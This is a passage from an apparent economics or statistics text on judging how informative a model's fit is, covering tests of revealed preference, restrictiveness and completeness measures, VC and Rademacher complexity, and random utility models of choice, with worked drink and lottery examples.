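The effect is large at realistic numbers of goods. Crawford and Tian simulated prices as varied as those in grocery records from 2,100 households in the Denver area. With ten purchases, random choices passed more than 90 per cent of the time once there were nine goods. With fifty purchases and twenty goods, they still passed 95 per cent of the time. Budgets cross more often when relative prices are more similar, which makes random choices less likely to pass. With 25 purchases, random choices reached a 90 per cent pass rate at 14 goods, but at 42 goods when the spread of prices was halved.

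Choosing budgets carefully can make the test easier for random shoppers to pass. To try to catch inconsistencies, some experimenters set each new budget so that the subject can just afford her previous basket. With ten goods and twenty choices, random shoppers passed 97 per cent of the time under this design, compared with 77 per cent when prices were drawn at random.

Analysts can also make the test harder for random choices to pass by restricting the utility function. With 24 goods and ten purchases, random choices satisfied GARP 99.96 per cent of the time. When Crawford and Tian required utility to be a sum of separate utilities for six groups of four goods, random choices passed only 0.5 per cent of the time. A pass is then much stronger evidence of utility maximization, but a failure could also mean that the goods were grouped wrongly.

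### What tolerance costs

The indices described in the previous section give partial credit to records that fail GARP, including records of random choices. Sippel repeated Bronars's procedure 1,000 times on each of three data sets, which covered his own laboratory experiment, purchases in a token economy and American national consumption. He lowered the efficiency level required for a pass in steps of one percentage point. Almost 90 per cent of the random records passed when the required level was 95 per cent, and more than 97 per cent passed when it was 90 per cent.

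Researchers had already treated passes at these levels as strong support for the theory. One study of the token economy reported that 37 of its 38 subjects passed at the 90 per cent level and described their choices as "highly consistent" with utility maximization. Sippel argued that a test with so little power could not distinguish the subjects from people choosing at random, though he did not conclude that they had chosen that way.

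Similarly, in the two-week example, the shopper who bought mostly the more expensive drink each week had an efficiency index of 0.75, and 35 out of 36 random shoppers would score at least as high. We learn more about her from her failure than we would have from a pass.

The same trade-off arises with pairwise choices. With three or four options, reversing one choice is always enough to make a pattern consistent with a ranking, so every pattern passes if the analyst forgives one mistake. With five options, forgiving one mistake raises the share of coin-flip patterns that pass from 12 to 59 per cent. Ten options leave more room for leniency. Coin flips make 30 of the 120 sets of three cyclic on average, so an agent's choices are far from random if only four sets are cyclic, even though she fails the exact test.

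Long records of choices between two goods also make it possible to allow some inconsistency and still reject most random choices. In an experiment on giving by Raymond Fisman, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits, 76 subjects each made 50 such choices. Hjertstrand lowered the required efficiency to the level each subject had reached, and random choices still failed 98.5 per cent of the time on average. No single cut-off for the index can therefore suit every experiment. Varian once mentioned 0.95 but said his reasons were mainly sentimental.

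### Is uniform randomness the right rival?

Bronars himself called random behaviour a "rather naive alternative". Few people choose at random from their budget line, so a test may easily detect Becker's random consumer but miss more plausible kinds of inconsistency.

One problem is that the budgets may cross where nobody chooses. Suppose a shopper in the two-week example buys a random amount of the more expensive drink, but always between 6 and 11 ounces. She can never violate GARP, although the test has some power against Becker's consumer. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, therefore draw the random choices from those that subjects actually made. In the experiment on generosity, many choices lay close to the points where budgets crossed, so Andreoni and his colleagues judge its design efficient even though there were few violations.

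People may also choose only partly at random. Hjertstrand mixed each subject's actual spending with uniformly random spending in varying proportions. Among subjects who made eight decisions and passed GARP, the test's average power was 74 per cent when all the spending was random and 28 per cent when half was. When a fifth was random, the power was essentially zero for most subjects. He also tried random spending that scattered around each subject's actual choices. Among subjects who made eleven decisions and passed, the power was then zero for half of them even when all the spending was random. For the same group, the test's power against Becker's consumer was 94 per cent.

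Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many purchases are needed to detect, with a given probability, any shopper whose behaviour differs from utility maximization by at least a given amount. They therefore don't have to choose a particular alternative to utility maximization. They assume that the shopper faces randomly drawn budgets and that small changes in prices or income cause only small changes in what she buys. With enough purchases, any pattern of demand that matches the record must then be close to her own. If hers is far from rational, no rational pattern will match, and the test will reject utility maximization. But calculating the number of purchases requires a limit on how sharply her demand can respond to prices and income, which is hard to know in practice.

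In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) start from the hypothesis that a shopper chooses at random. They reject it only if her record is more consistent than chance would readily explain. Their random shopper draws the proportions of goods in her basket from any fixed distribution, regardless of prices or her budget. In their example, Ann and Bob share a household and flip a coin to decide who does the weekly shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, and Bob does the reverse.

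If a shopper behaves this way, the proportions she chose one week could just as easily have turned up in any other week. The test shuffles them among the recorded budgets, scales each basket to use up its budget, and calculates Afriat's efficiency index for each arrangement. In an example with nine purchases, the actual index is 0.984, and 2.49 per cent of the 362,880 possible arrangements score at least as high. An analyst who accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly rejecting randomness would reject it here, but one who accepts only a 1 per cent risk would not. With two purchases there are only two arrangements, so the test cannot reject randomness at either level.

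In simulations by Cherchye and colleagues, the test recognized a larger share of near-maximizers as the number of goods grew. With eight purchases and a 5 per cent risk, the share rose from 22 per cent with two goods to 98 per cent with sixteen. This seems to conflict with Crawford and Tian's result, but the two studies define random shoppers differently. A shopper who divides her money at random buys half as much of a good, on average, when its price doubles, much as a utility maximizer might. A shopper who picks the proportions of goods at random doesn't shift towards those that have become cheaper, so her choices are easier to tell apart from a maximizer's.

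The test can fail to detect definite preferences. If a shopper always wants cereal and milk in the same proportions, shuffling her record leaves it unchanged, so the test cannot reject randomness for her. A failure to reject is therefore not evidence that a shopper chooses at random.

Cherchye and colleagues rejected randomness at the 1 per cent level for 72 per cent of the subjects who made the 50 choices between keeping and giving. They also analysed the grocery purchases of 494 American consumers, grouped into up to 26 four-week periods. Here they could reject randomness at the same level for only 10 per cent of consumers, even though the median efficiency index was 0.97, close to perfect.

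They also tried a narrower model, in which each dollar left over for other things adds the same amount of utility. The median index fell to 0.84, but the share of consumers for whom they could reject random choice rose to 24 per cent. For many of these consumers, the narrower model fitted worse but gave stronger evidence against random choice, because shuffled purchases rarely fitted it as well as the real ones.

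## When a good statistical fit is informative

As the grocery records illustrate, the closeness of a fit can't by itself show how informative the fit is. The psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler made a similar point in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000) about their own field, where theories with adjustable parameters often gained support by fitting data closely. They argued that a reader also needs to know which outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those outcomes, and how likely those outcomes were beforehand.

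An analyst who allows ties can give every option the same utility. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2020) point out in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that this function is compatible with any choice. We therefore learn nothing about the agent from its perfect fit.

A wrong model can also fit when the data are noisy. Suppose a model implies that a subject will pick coffee over tea at least half the time, and she picks it in six trials out of ten. The model fits, but a subject who picks coffee only 40 per cent of the time would still pick it in six or more of ten trials about one time in six. Picking coffee in 60 of 100 trials would be far more convincing, because such a subject would do so at least that many times with a probability of less than one in 10,000.

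A model may also rule out only choices that nobody expected. For example, the claim that people prefer $20 to $10 rules out one of the two possible choices, but hardly anyone would have chosen the $10.

Roberts and Pashler could find no theory in psychology that was supported mainly by good fits and had led to demonstrable progress. They advised researchers to work out what a theory predicts regardless of its parameter values, and then check whether plausible results would have contradicted it.

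### How far a fit should move belief

Suppose the hypothesis is that an agent chooses by a stable ranking, and that a ranking would fit her choices well with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a good fit multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. This would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 53 per cent. If the probability of a good fit were only 0.05 when the hypothesis is false, a good fit would multiply the odds by 18 and raise the probability from 50 to 95 per cent.

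The probability that a model fits if it is false usually matters more than the probability that it fits if it is true. A demanding model that fits with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.02 if it is false has a ratio of 30. It is less likely to fit than the model with a ratio of 18, but a good fit is stronger evidence for it.

The hypothesis can be false in many ways. Suppose that if it is false, the agent is equally likely to be flipping coins, in which case a ranking fits with probability 0.05, or picking whichever option comes first alphabetically, in which case a ranking always fits. The probability of a good fit when the hypothesis is false is then 0.525, and the ratio drops from 18 to about 1.7. Adding more pairs would push the coin-flipper's chance of fitting towards zero, but the ratio could never rise above 2, because the probability of a good fit when the hypothesis is false would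 still be at least 0.5.

Some psychologists have tried to judge a fit by the model's flexibility alone. Veksler, Myers and Gluck (2015) proposed measuring flexibility as the proportion of all possible data patterns that a model can predict. In *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) replied that this proportion is not a reliable measure of complexity. They showed that it can fail to identify the more complex of two models even when one is a special case of the other and the answer should be obvious.

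The number of outcomes a model can produce can be a misleading measure of its flexibility. For example, one model of ten choices between coffee and tea might fix the chance of coffee at a half, while another allows any chance from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. The second model is more flexible, but both can produce all 1,024 sequences of choices, so counting possible sequences doesn't distinguish them.

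Evans and his colleagues instead recommend established methods such as the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of two models' likelihoods, each averaged over the model's possible parameter values. If the subject picks coffee nine times out of ten, the fixed model gives her exact sequence a probability of 1/1,024 and the flexible model gives it 1/110, so the data favour the flexible model by about nine to one. If she picks coffee five times, the flexible model's probability is only 1/2,772, and the data favour the fixed model by 2.7 to one. At its best setting, the flexible model fits those five coffees exactly as well as the fixed one, but its average likelihood is lower because the average includes chances of coffee that fit her choices poorly.

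Normalized maximum likelihood, another recommended method, accounts more directly for what a model could have fitted. The analyst divides the model's best likelihood for the observed sequence by the sum of its best likelihoods for every possible sequence. That sum is 1 for the fixed model and about 4.7 for the flexible one, so with five coffees the fixed model's score is about 4.7 times as high.

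### Fitting coin flips

A ranking can fit a good deal of noise. Suppose a coin flip decides each choice between two of three drinks. The best ranking, the one that agrees with the most answers, matches all three answers 75 per cent of the time and two of the three otherwise, for an average of 91.7 per cent. With four drinks, the best ranking matches all six answers 37.5 per cent of the time and five of the six otherwise, for an average of 89.6 per cent.

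If the agent flips again for the same pairs, each ranking will be right half the time. The in-sample figures are high only because the analyst chose the ranking after seeing the flips. This is overfitting, which means adjusting a model to accidents of the data that will not recur.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how much data a class of models can always fit. For rankings, it is the largest number of pairs an analyst can choose such that every possible set of answers matches some ranking.

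The VC dimension of rankings of n options is n − 1. To see why, suppose each option is a dot and each pair in the data is a line between two dots. Any n lines must form at least one closed loop, since n dots can hold at most n − 1 lines without one. The agent's answers might run round that loop, with each option chosen over the next, and then no ranking fits them. So for any set of n pairs, some possible set of answers fits no ranking. But n − 1 lines can join all the dots without making a loop, and then every possible set of answers fits some ranking. *Semantic Sort* (2013), a study of how to learn which words people consider related, gives a similar proof.

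With 100 options, an analyst can choose 99 pairs that some ranking will fit whatever the agent answers. A table that records a separate answer for each pair has a much larger VC dimension, 4,950, the number of pairs. *Semantic Sort* explains that such a table is useless for prediction because one answer can't be used to predict another. For noise-free choices, the number of randomly drawn examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy on new ones grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, so rankings need far fewer examples than the table does.

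But a perfect fit to more than n − 1 pairs isn't necessarily informative. The ring of ten drinks has one more comparison than the VC dimension, yet a utility model can almost always perfectly fit choices made by coin flips. Once the number of pairs exceeds the VC dimension, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed, but it can still be very likely.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

Many utility models predict amounts as well as rankings, and for these an exact fit is too much to ask. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, distinguishes two reasons why such a model may predict badly. It may miss a pattern in behaviour, or the recorded facts may not be enough for any model to predict well. Completeness separates the two by comparing the model with a crude baseline and with the best prediction that anyone could make from the same facts:

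completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error).

A model that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that predicts as well as possible scores 1.

Economists have measured the completeness of prospect theory, a rival to expected utility that allows for the distorted odds Edwards found among bettors. One experiment asked 179 people for their certainty equivalents of 25 lotteries, meaning the sure amounts they valued the same as each lottery. If a lottery pays H with probability p and L otherwise, a common version of the theory predicts the certainty equivalent c from

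c^α = w(p) × H^α + (1 − w(p)) × L^α, where w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The parameter α sets the curvature of the utility of money, while γ and δ distort the probability. When all three equal 1, c is the lottery's average payoff, which serves as the baseline. In a 2020 version of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang report a mean squared error of 98.32 for the baseline, 63.75 for prospect theory and 61.87 for the best prediction. Prospect theory therefore achieves 34.57 of the possible 36.45 reduction in error, a completeness of about 95 per cent.

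That result looks like strong support for the theory, unless the theory would have fitted almost any answers. To find out, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in the published version of *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, generated 1,000 random sets of certainty equivalents. They kept each amount between the lottery's two prizes and gave better lotteries higher amounts, because they already knew that prospect theory has these properties. They then fitted the theory to each set. The theory's restrictiveness is its average error on these sets divided by the baseline's average error. A model that fits every set perfectly scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1.

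Prospect theory scored 0.28 for restrictiveness, so it fitted invented behaviour well with only three parameters. Disappointment aversion, a two-parameter rival, was more restrictive at 0.47, but it was only 27 per cent complete on the real answers. The 2020 version of the study reports that prospect theory was on average 71 per cent complete on invented answers and 95 per cent complete on real ones. It therefore fits real answers better than we would expect from its flexibility alone, but by much less than one might assume from the 95 per cent figure.

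Selten's area, the share of possible outcomes that a theory allows, may not reflect differences of this kind. Suppose someone states what they would pay for a small coffee and for a large one, each between $0 and $1. One model requires the large coffee to be worth more. Another divides the square of possible price pairs into a fine checkerboard and allows only the black squares. Both models allow half of the pairs, but every pair lies close to a black square, so the checkerboard model is almost never far wrong. Fudenberg and his colleagues estimate restrictiveness in an example of this form at about 0.30 for the first model and 0.02 for the second.

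Counting a model's parameters doesn't reliably show how restrictive it is. Fudenberg and his colleagues compared models of how people play unfamiliar games and found that one with two parameters was almost exactly as restrictive as one with a single parameter. In *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, Bonifay, Cai and colleagues (2025) likewise reject the idea that a parameter count fully captures the complexity of factor models, which explain test scores by a few hidden traits.

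However, restrictiveness depends on the invented data, just as power depends on the rival the analyst has in mind. Slight changes to how the certainty equivalents were drawn in the 2020 study gave prospect theory restrictiveness scores from 0.17 to 0.41. The score was 0.50 on lotteries with three prizes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence for the theory.

### Procedures that choose their own model

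An analyst may also try many formulas and report the one that fits best. The final formula's restrictiveness then understates how much the analyst could have fitted. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) therefore measure the restrictiveness of the whole procedure, including the search for a model. They generate a random rule for valuing lotteries, give the procedure a noise-free sample of the rule's valuations, and test the procedure's predictions on other lotteries. The procedure's restrictiveness at that sample size is its average error divided by the baseline's.

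In one comparison, two procedures used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the same instructions to write a program that predicts certainty equivalents. In the first, called a completion, the model wrote the program without running any code. In the second, an agent could run code on the data for up to 20 rounds before submitting its program. The two procedures had almost identical completeness on the real lottery answers, at 0.988 and 0.989. With samples of 100 lotteries, however, the completion's restrictiveness was 0.328 and the agent's was 0.025.

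On the real answers, both procedures always chose a formula from the family that includes prospect theory, in which a person weights probabilities and values prizes separately. On the invented rules, the completion still chose from that family 92 per cent of the time, while the agent did so only 10 per cent of the time and otherwise found something that fitted better. Although the two programs were of the same kind, the agent's good fit to the real answers was less informative, because the agent would probably also have fitted the answers if people had behaved quite differently.

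A high score can also come from poor searching. When the completion procedure could think for longer before answering, its restrictiveness fell to 0.087 and its completeness stayed at 0.988. The original score of 0.328 therefore partly reflected how little effort it had made. An ordinary economic model did better on this count: prospect theory with δ fixed at 1 had a restrictiveness of 0.584 and nearly the same completeness as the full theory. (The language model may also have seen the lottery data in training, since they are public.)

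### The link to random signs

Rademacher complexity is a related measure from computer science. The analyst labels each observation +1 or −1 by a coin flip, finds the model in the class that best predicts the labels, and subtracts the share of labels it misses from the share it matches. The complexity is the average of this difference over many sets of flips. The best rankings of three drinks matched 91.7 per cent of coin flips and missed 8.3 per cent, so the complexity of rankings on the three pairs is 0.83. For four drinks it is 0.79.

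Ellis and Neff (2026), in *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness*, show that Rademacher complexity is closely related to restrictiveness. If the invented data are coin flips and the analyst measures error as one minus agreement, the Rademacher complexity for a given sample equals one minus the model's average error. Restrictiveness therefore has a practical meaning in that case, because Rademacher complexity limits how far a model's in-sample performance can exceed its performance on new data.

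An in-sample fit is hard to dismiss as overfitting when it is much better than a ranking could achieve on random choices. A standard bound on Rademacher complexity implies that if a coin flip decided the choice in each of the 4,950 pairs of 100 options, the best-fitting ranking would match at most about 69 per cent of the choices on average. For 1,000 options the limit is about 58 per cent. A ranking that agrees with 90 per cent of an agent's choices across all those pairs therefore reflects a real pattern, even if the analyst held out no data for testing.

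Coin flips are too weak a benchmark for some purposes, though. As observations accumulate, Rademacher complexity falls to zero for every yes-or-no model with a finite VC dimension, so in the limit all such models look equally restrictive. Ellis and Neff give the example of expected utility and a broader theory that contains it, neither of which can fit coin flips given enough data. An analyst can still distinguish the two by simulating choices by agents who follow the broader theory, since expected utility will fail to fit some of those agents.

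### What held-out accuracy excludes

Overfitting cannot explain a model's accuracy on choices that were not used to fit it. If the agent chose by flipping a coin, a model could predict more than half of its new choices only by luck, and would get 70 or more out of 100 right only about four times in 100,000. High accuracy on new choices therefore shows that the agent's choices follow some pattern and that the model has captured at least part of it.

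How well held-out choices test a utility model depends on which ones the analyst holds back. Suppose an agent always picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. If each pair appears several times and the analyst holds back only some of the repetitions, a table of her past answers predicts the rest perfectly, even though no utility function fits them. Holding back every repetition of a pair is a better test, because the table has no entry for that pair, while a ranking often implies an answer. Holding back every choice that involves a particular drink is a harder test still. A model with a separate utility for each drink has none for a drink missing from the data, so the analyst needs a rule that assigns utilities to new drinks, such as a formula based on price and sweetness.

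Held-out accuracy doesn't show that the model would have failed if the agent had behaved differently. Prospect theory's 95 per cent completeness was measured on held-out data, but Fudenberg and his colleagues note that, with enough data, the theory would also have predicted well for almost any agents who preferred better lotteries to worse ones. They add in the 2020 version that held-out testing tends to favour increasingly flexible models as the data grow, because the risk of overfitting shrinks.

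A model that predicts choices well may still get the agent's other responses wrong. Fudenberg, Gao and You also simulated shoppers choosing among competing products and fitted three standard demand models. The two more flexible models matched the products' market shares better than the simplest one, but were no better at predicting how demand would respond to a price change.

Held-out choices also usually come from the same source as the choices used to fit the model. As Liang explains, testing on them estimates how well the model will predict new data of the same kind, not how well it will perform on a different kind of problem. Any feature that correlates with the chosen options in both sets of data can predict choices equally well whether or not the agent cares about it.

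A responder that always picks the longer of two descriptions would rank "lemonade" first, then "coffee", "water" and "tea". Like the agent who chooses alphabetically, it never produces a cycle, and a ranking fitted to three of its six choices among these drinks can predict the other three perfectly. A utility function equal to the number of letters also predicts every choice between new drinks whose names differ in length. This function has no free parameters, so it is as restrictive as a model can be, and coin flips would almost never match its predictions over many pairs.

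More data would not expose the responder either. Chambers and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the preference that disagrees with the fewest observed choices approaches the subject's true preference as choices accumulate. But they assume that the subject has a preference and follows it more often than not. Applied to this responder, the method would recover the ranking by length.

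Rewording a single option would show that the responder's choices depend on the wording. If the analyst replaces "tea" with "a cup of tea that has gone cold", the responder picks it over all three other drinks. The ranking fitted to the original names then gets every choice involving tea wrong, and its accuracy over the six pairs falls from 100 to 50 per cent. An analyst who always used the same description for each option would never see this, however many pairs she held back.

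An analyst who can't reword the options can at least use the length rule as the baseline. Suppose a fitted utility model predicts 90 per cent of an agent's held-out choices, the best possible prediction would get 95 per cent, and picking the longer description would get 85 per cent. The model's completeness is 89 per cent (40/45) against a coin-flip baseline of 50 per cent, but 50 per cent (5/10) against the length rule.

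## Random utility models for choices that vary

Suppose an agent chooses 30 times from each pair of three drinks. She picks coffee over tea 18 times, tea over juice 18 times, and coffee over juice 26 times. The best single ranking (coffee, tea, juice) matches 62 of these 90 choices. It doesn't explain the other 28, or why she picks coffee over juice more often than over tea. Random utility models, which let the ranking or utilities vary between choices, predict how often she picks each drink from each pair.

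### Distributions over rankings

The most general random utility model gives each possible ranking a probability. The agent draws a ranking at random for each choice and picks whichever option is higher in it. Her probability of picking coffee over tea is therefore the total probability of the rankings with coffee above tea. This distribution reproduces her record exactly:

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
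|---|---|
| Coffee, tea, juice | 10/30 |
| Coffee, juice, tea | 8/30 |
| Tea, coffee, juice | 8/30 |
| Juice, tea, coffee | 4/30 |

For example, coffee is above juice in every ranking except the last, so coffee is chosen over juice in 26 of 30 choices. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that pairwise choice probabilities come from a distribution over rankings if and only if they come from randomly drawn utilities that never tie.

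Some records fit no distribution over rankings. Consider three statements: coffee is above tea, tea is above juice, and juice is above coffee. In any ranking, at least one of them is true and at least one is false, because otherwise the drinks would form a cycle. The number of true statements is therefore always one or two, and its average over any distribution of rankings lies between 1 and 2. That average is the sum of the three probabilities taken round the loop:

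1 ≤ P(coffee over tea) + P(tea over juice) + P(juice over coffee) ≤ 2.

For the agent above, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.13 = 1.33. If she had picked coffee over tea 90 per cent of the time and tea over juice 90 per cent of the time, she would have had to pick coffee over juice at least 80 per cent of the time to satisfy the triangle condition. Si (2026) notes in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that for three options this condition is both necessary and sufficient, and that about two-thirds of all possible triples of probabilities satisfy it.

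With four or five options, checking the condition for every three of them is enough. Larger sets need further conditions. *Testing transitivity of preferences* gives a total of 910 inequalities for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight.

The triangle condition doesn't exclude coin flipping. If an agent flips a fair coin for every choice, her three probabilities are each 0.5 and sum to 1.5, and a distribution that makes all six rankings equally likely fits them perfectly. If she chooses once from every pair of ten drinks, her choices will almost never fit a single ranking. But if she chooses thousands of times from each pair, a random utility model will fit her frequencies very well, and only frequencies far from one half are evidence against coin flipping.

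### Fitting the Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models

Analysts usually fit narrower models that give each option only one or two numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, which economists know as logit, gives each option a utility u and predicts

P(x over y) = e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)).

If we write v for e^u and call it the option's weight, this becomes v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)). An option with twice the weight of another is chosen over it two times out of three.

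To fit the model, the analyst finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. These are the weights at which each drink's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Coffee won 44 times, tea 30 times and juice 16 times. Equal weights would give each drink 30 expected wins, which is too few for coffee and too many for juice. The analyst raises coffee's weight, lowers juice's, recalculates and repeats until the expected and actual wins match, at weights of 4 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for juice. With these weights, coffee is expected to beat tea in 4/6 of 30 trials and juice in 4/5 of 30 trials, which makes 20 + 24 = 44 wins.

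| Choice | Observed, out of 30 | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee over tea | 18 | 20 |
| Tea over juice | 18 | 20 |
| Coffee over juice | 26 | 24 |

If the model were true, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large about 15 per cent of the time, so these 90 choices don't rule the model out. The fitted utilities, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, are the logarithms of the weights. Only the differences between them matter, because adding the same amount to all three leaves every prediction unchanged.

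A Thurstonian model draws each option's utility from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the draws are independent, the difference between two utilities is also normal, and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

To fit this model to the same record, we convert the frequencies into values of z. A frequency of 0.6 corresponds to z = 0.253, and 26/30 to z = 1.111. Multiplying each z by the square root for its pair gives the gap between the pair's two means. The gap from coffee to tea plus the gap from tea to juice must equal the gap from coffee to juice. If all three standard deviations were equal, this would require 0.253 + 0.253 = 1.111, which is false.

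The model fits if tea's utility varies more than the others. With σ = 1 for coffee and juice, the gaps add up when

2 × 0.253 × √(1 + σ(tea)²) = 1.111 × √2,

which gives tea a standard deviation of about 2.9. The means are then 0.79 for coffee, 0 for tea and −0.79 for juice. On this account, tea's appeal swings so widely that it often beats coffee and often loses to juice.

The perfect fit is unsurprising because the model has four adjustable numbers for three frequencies, even after the analyst has fixed the zero point and the unit of the scale. Other values of those numbers would fit equally well.

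### What each model excludes

In an independent Thurstonian model, x is chosen over y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean, so majority choices can't form a cycle. The model satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that if x is chosen over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then x is chosen over z at least half the time.

When x beats y and y beats z, each more than half the time, the model also requires x to beat z more often than the smaller of those two frequencies. This is because the standard deviation of the utility difference between x and z is less than the sum of the standard deviations for the other two pairs. If all three standard deviations are equal, x must beat z at least as often as the larger of the two frequencies. This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, also holds in the Bradley–Terry model.

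The conditions differ greatly in how many triples they allow. Here the shares treat every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely:

| Model or condition | Requirement for three options | Share of triples allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | No majority cycle | 3/4 |
| Any distribution over rankings | Sum round the loop between 1 and 2 | 2/3 |
| Independent Thurstonian | No majority cycle, and x beats z more often than the smaller of the other two frequencies | 1/2 |
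| Strong stochastic transitivity | No majority cycle, and x beats z at least as often as the larger of the other two frequencies | 1/4 |
| Bradley–Terry | The odds of x over z equal the odds of x over y times the odds of y over z | 0 |

The combinations of probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model allows make up a zero share of all possible combinations, because any two of the probabilities determine the third. A close fit over many trials is therefore much more informative for this model than for the others, but it can't rule out that the agent is flipping a coin, because the model fits coin flipping with equal weights.

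Weak stochastic transitivity allows more triples of choice probabilities than distributions over rankings do, but it rules out some that those distributions allow. Suppose an agent picks x over y and y over z 90 per cent of the time each, and x over z 60 per cent of the time. Her majority choices form no cycle, so she satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But her probabilities of picking x over y, y over z and z over x add up to 2.2, and no distribution over rankings can give a sum above 2.

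### Choices from larger menus

Distributions over rankings also make predictions about menus of three or more options. To test them, an analyst who has choice probabilities from every menu calculates a Block–Marschak polynomial for each option x and each menu A that contains it:

K(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) P(x, B).

The sum runs over every menu B that contains all of A, |B| is the number of options in B, and P(x, B) is the probability of picking x from B. If the agent draws rankings at random, K(x, A) is the probability of drawing one in which x is above everything else in A and below everything outside A, so it can't be negative. The data fit a distribution over rankings if and only if none of the polynomials K(x, A) is negative (*Irrational Random Utility Models*, 2024). Block and Marschak showed that this condition is necessary, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that it is sufficient.

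For tea on the menu of tea and juice, the polynomial is

P(tea from tea and juice) − P(tea from all three).

Adding coffee to the menu therefore can't make the agent more likely to choose tea. Real agents sometimes break this rule. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) lists "decoy" effects among the well-documented anomalies. In these cases, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others can make agents choose the better one more often.

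The polynomials also limit how far the probability of choosing an option can fall as the menu grows. Suppose an agent picks tea over coffee 60 per cent of the time and tea over juice 60 per cent of the time, but picks tea from all three only 10 per cent of the time. The polynomial for tea on the menu containing only tea is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1. Because this is negative, no distribution over rankings fits. If tea ranks above coffee in 60 per cent of her rankings and above juice in 60 per cent, it must rank above both in at least 20 per cent, so she should pick tea from all three at least that often.

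Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, apply similar reasoning to advertising. In their example, a product has 70 per cent of the market when the shop promotes nothing, 45 per cent when it promotes either of two rivals alone, and 10 per cent when it promotes both. These shares rule out the possibility that promotion only raises the utility of the promoted product. If it did, promoting either rival alone would take 25 per cent of the market from the first product, so promoting both could take at most 50 per cent and would leave it with at least 20.

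### A majority cycle from consistent rankings

Suppose an agent uses three rankings, each a third of the time:

- coffee, tea, juice
- tea, juice, coffee
- juice, coffee, tea

Coffee is above tea in two of the three rankings, tea is above juice in two, and juice is above coffee in two. She therefore picks coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, each with probability 2/3. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet found this pattern in majority voting. A random utility model can produce it, since she follows a ranking every time and the three probabilities add up to exactly 2, the maximum such a model allows.

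Suppose a person chooses coffee over tea, tea over juice, and juice over coffee, each more than half the time. No independent Thurstonian model fits these choices, because coffee's mean utility would have to be higher than tea's, tea's higher than juice's, and juice's higher than coffee's. Letting the utilities be correlated doesn't help if they are jointly normal, because the option with the higher mean is still chosen more than half the time.

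If she chose 30 times from each pair and picked the favoured drink 20 times, every drink would win 30 of its 60 trials. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same weight, as though she were indifferent. A test of fit would probably reveal the mistake, because chance would produce a mismatch that large in only about two of every thousand records. An analyst who stopped there might conclude that she has no preferences, even though only the narrower model has failed.

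Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe how someone with a simple, stable goal could make majority choices that form a cycle. A student's advisor picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different buildings during the week. Her goal stays the same, but her ranking of the three places depends on the day.

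### The dispute over Tversky's gambles

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether majority cycles in experiments come from cyclic preferences or from changing rankings. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that "consistent and predictable intransitivities can be demonstrated" under the right conditions. He used five gambles in which a larger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. He expected people to overlook the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to take the better chance when comparing the two extremes, so that their choices would form a cycle.

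Tversky screened 18 volunteers, selected eight who seemed prone to such cycles, and had each of them choose 20 times from every pair. He counted a gamble as preferred if the subject chose it most of the time, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed his results with a corrected statistical test and found that only one of the violations was significant.

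Regenwetter and colleagues objected to the condition because the advisor would violate it too. They instead tested the triangle condition, which for five gambles holds exactly when some distribution over rankings fits the choice frequencies. Six of Tversky's eight subjects had frequencies outside the permitted range, but only one was far enough outside to make chance an unlikely explanation.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting records, 23 satisfied the condition exactly, and only two, both from the same student, violated it significantly. The test was not easy to pass, since it rejected 76.6 per cent of the agents they simulated using 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that no distribution over rankings fits.

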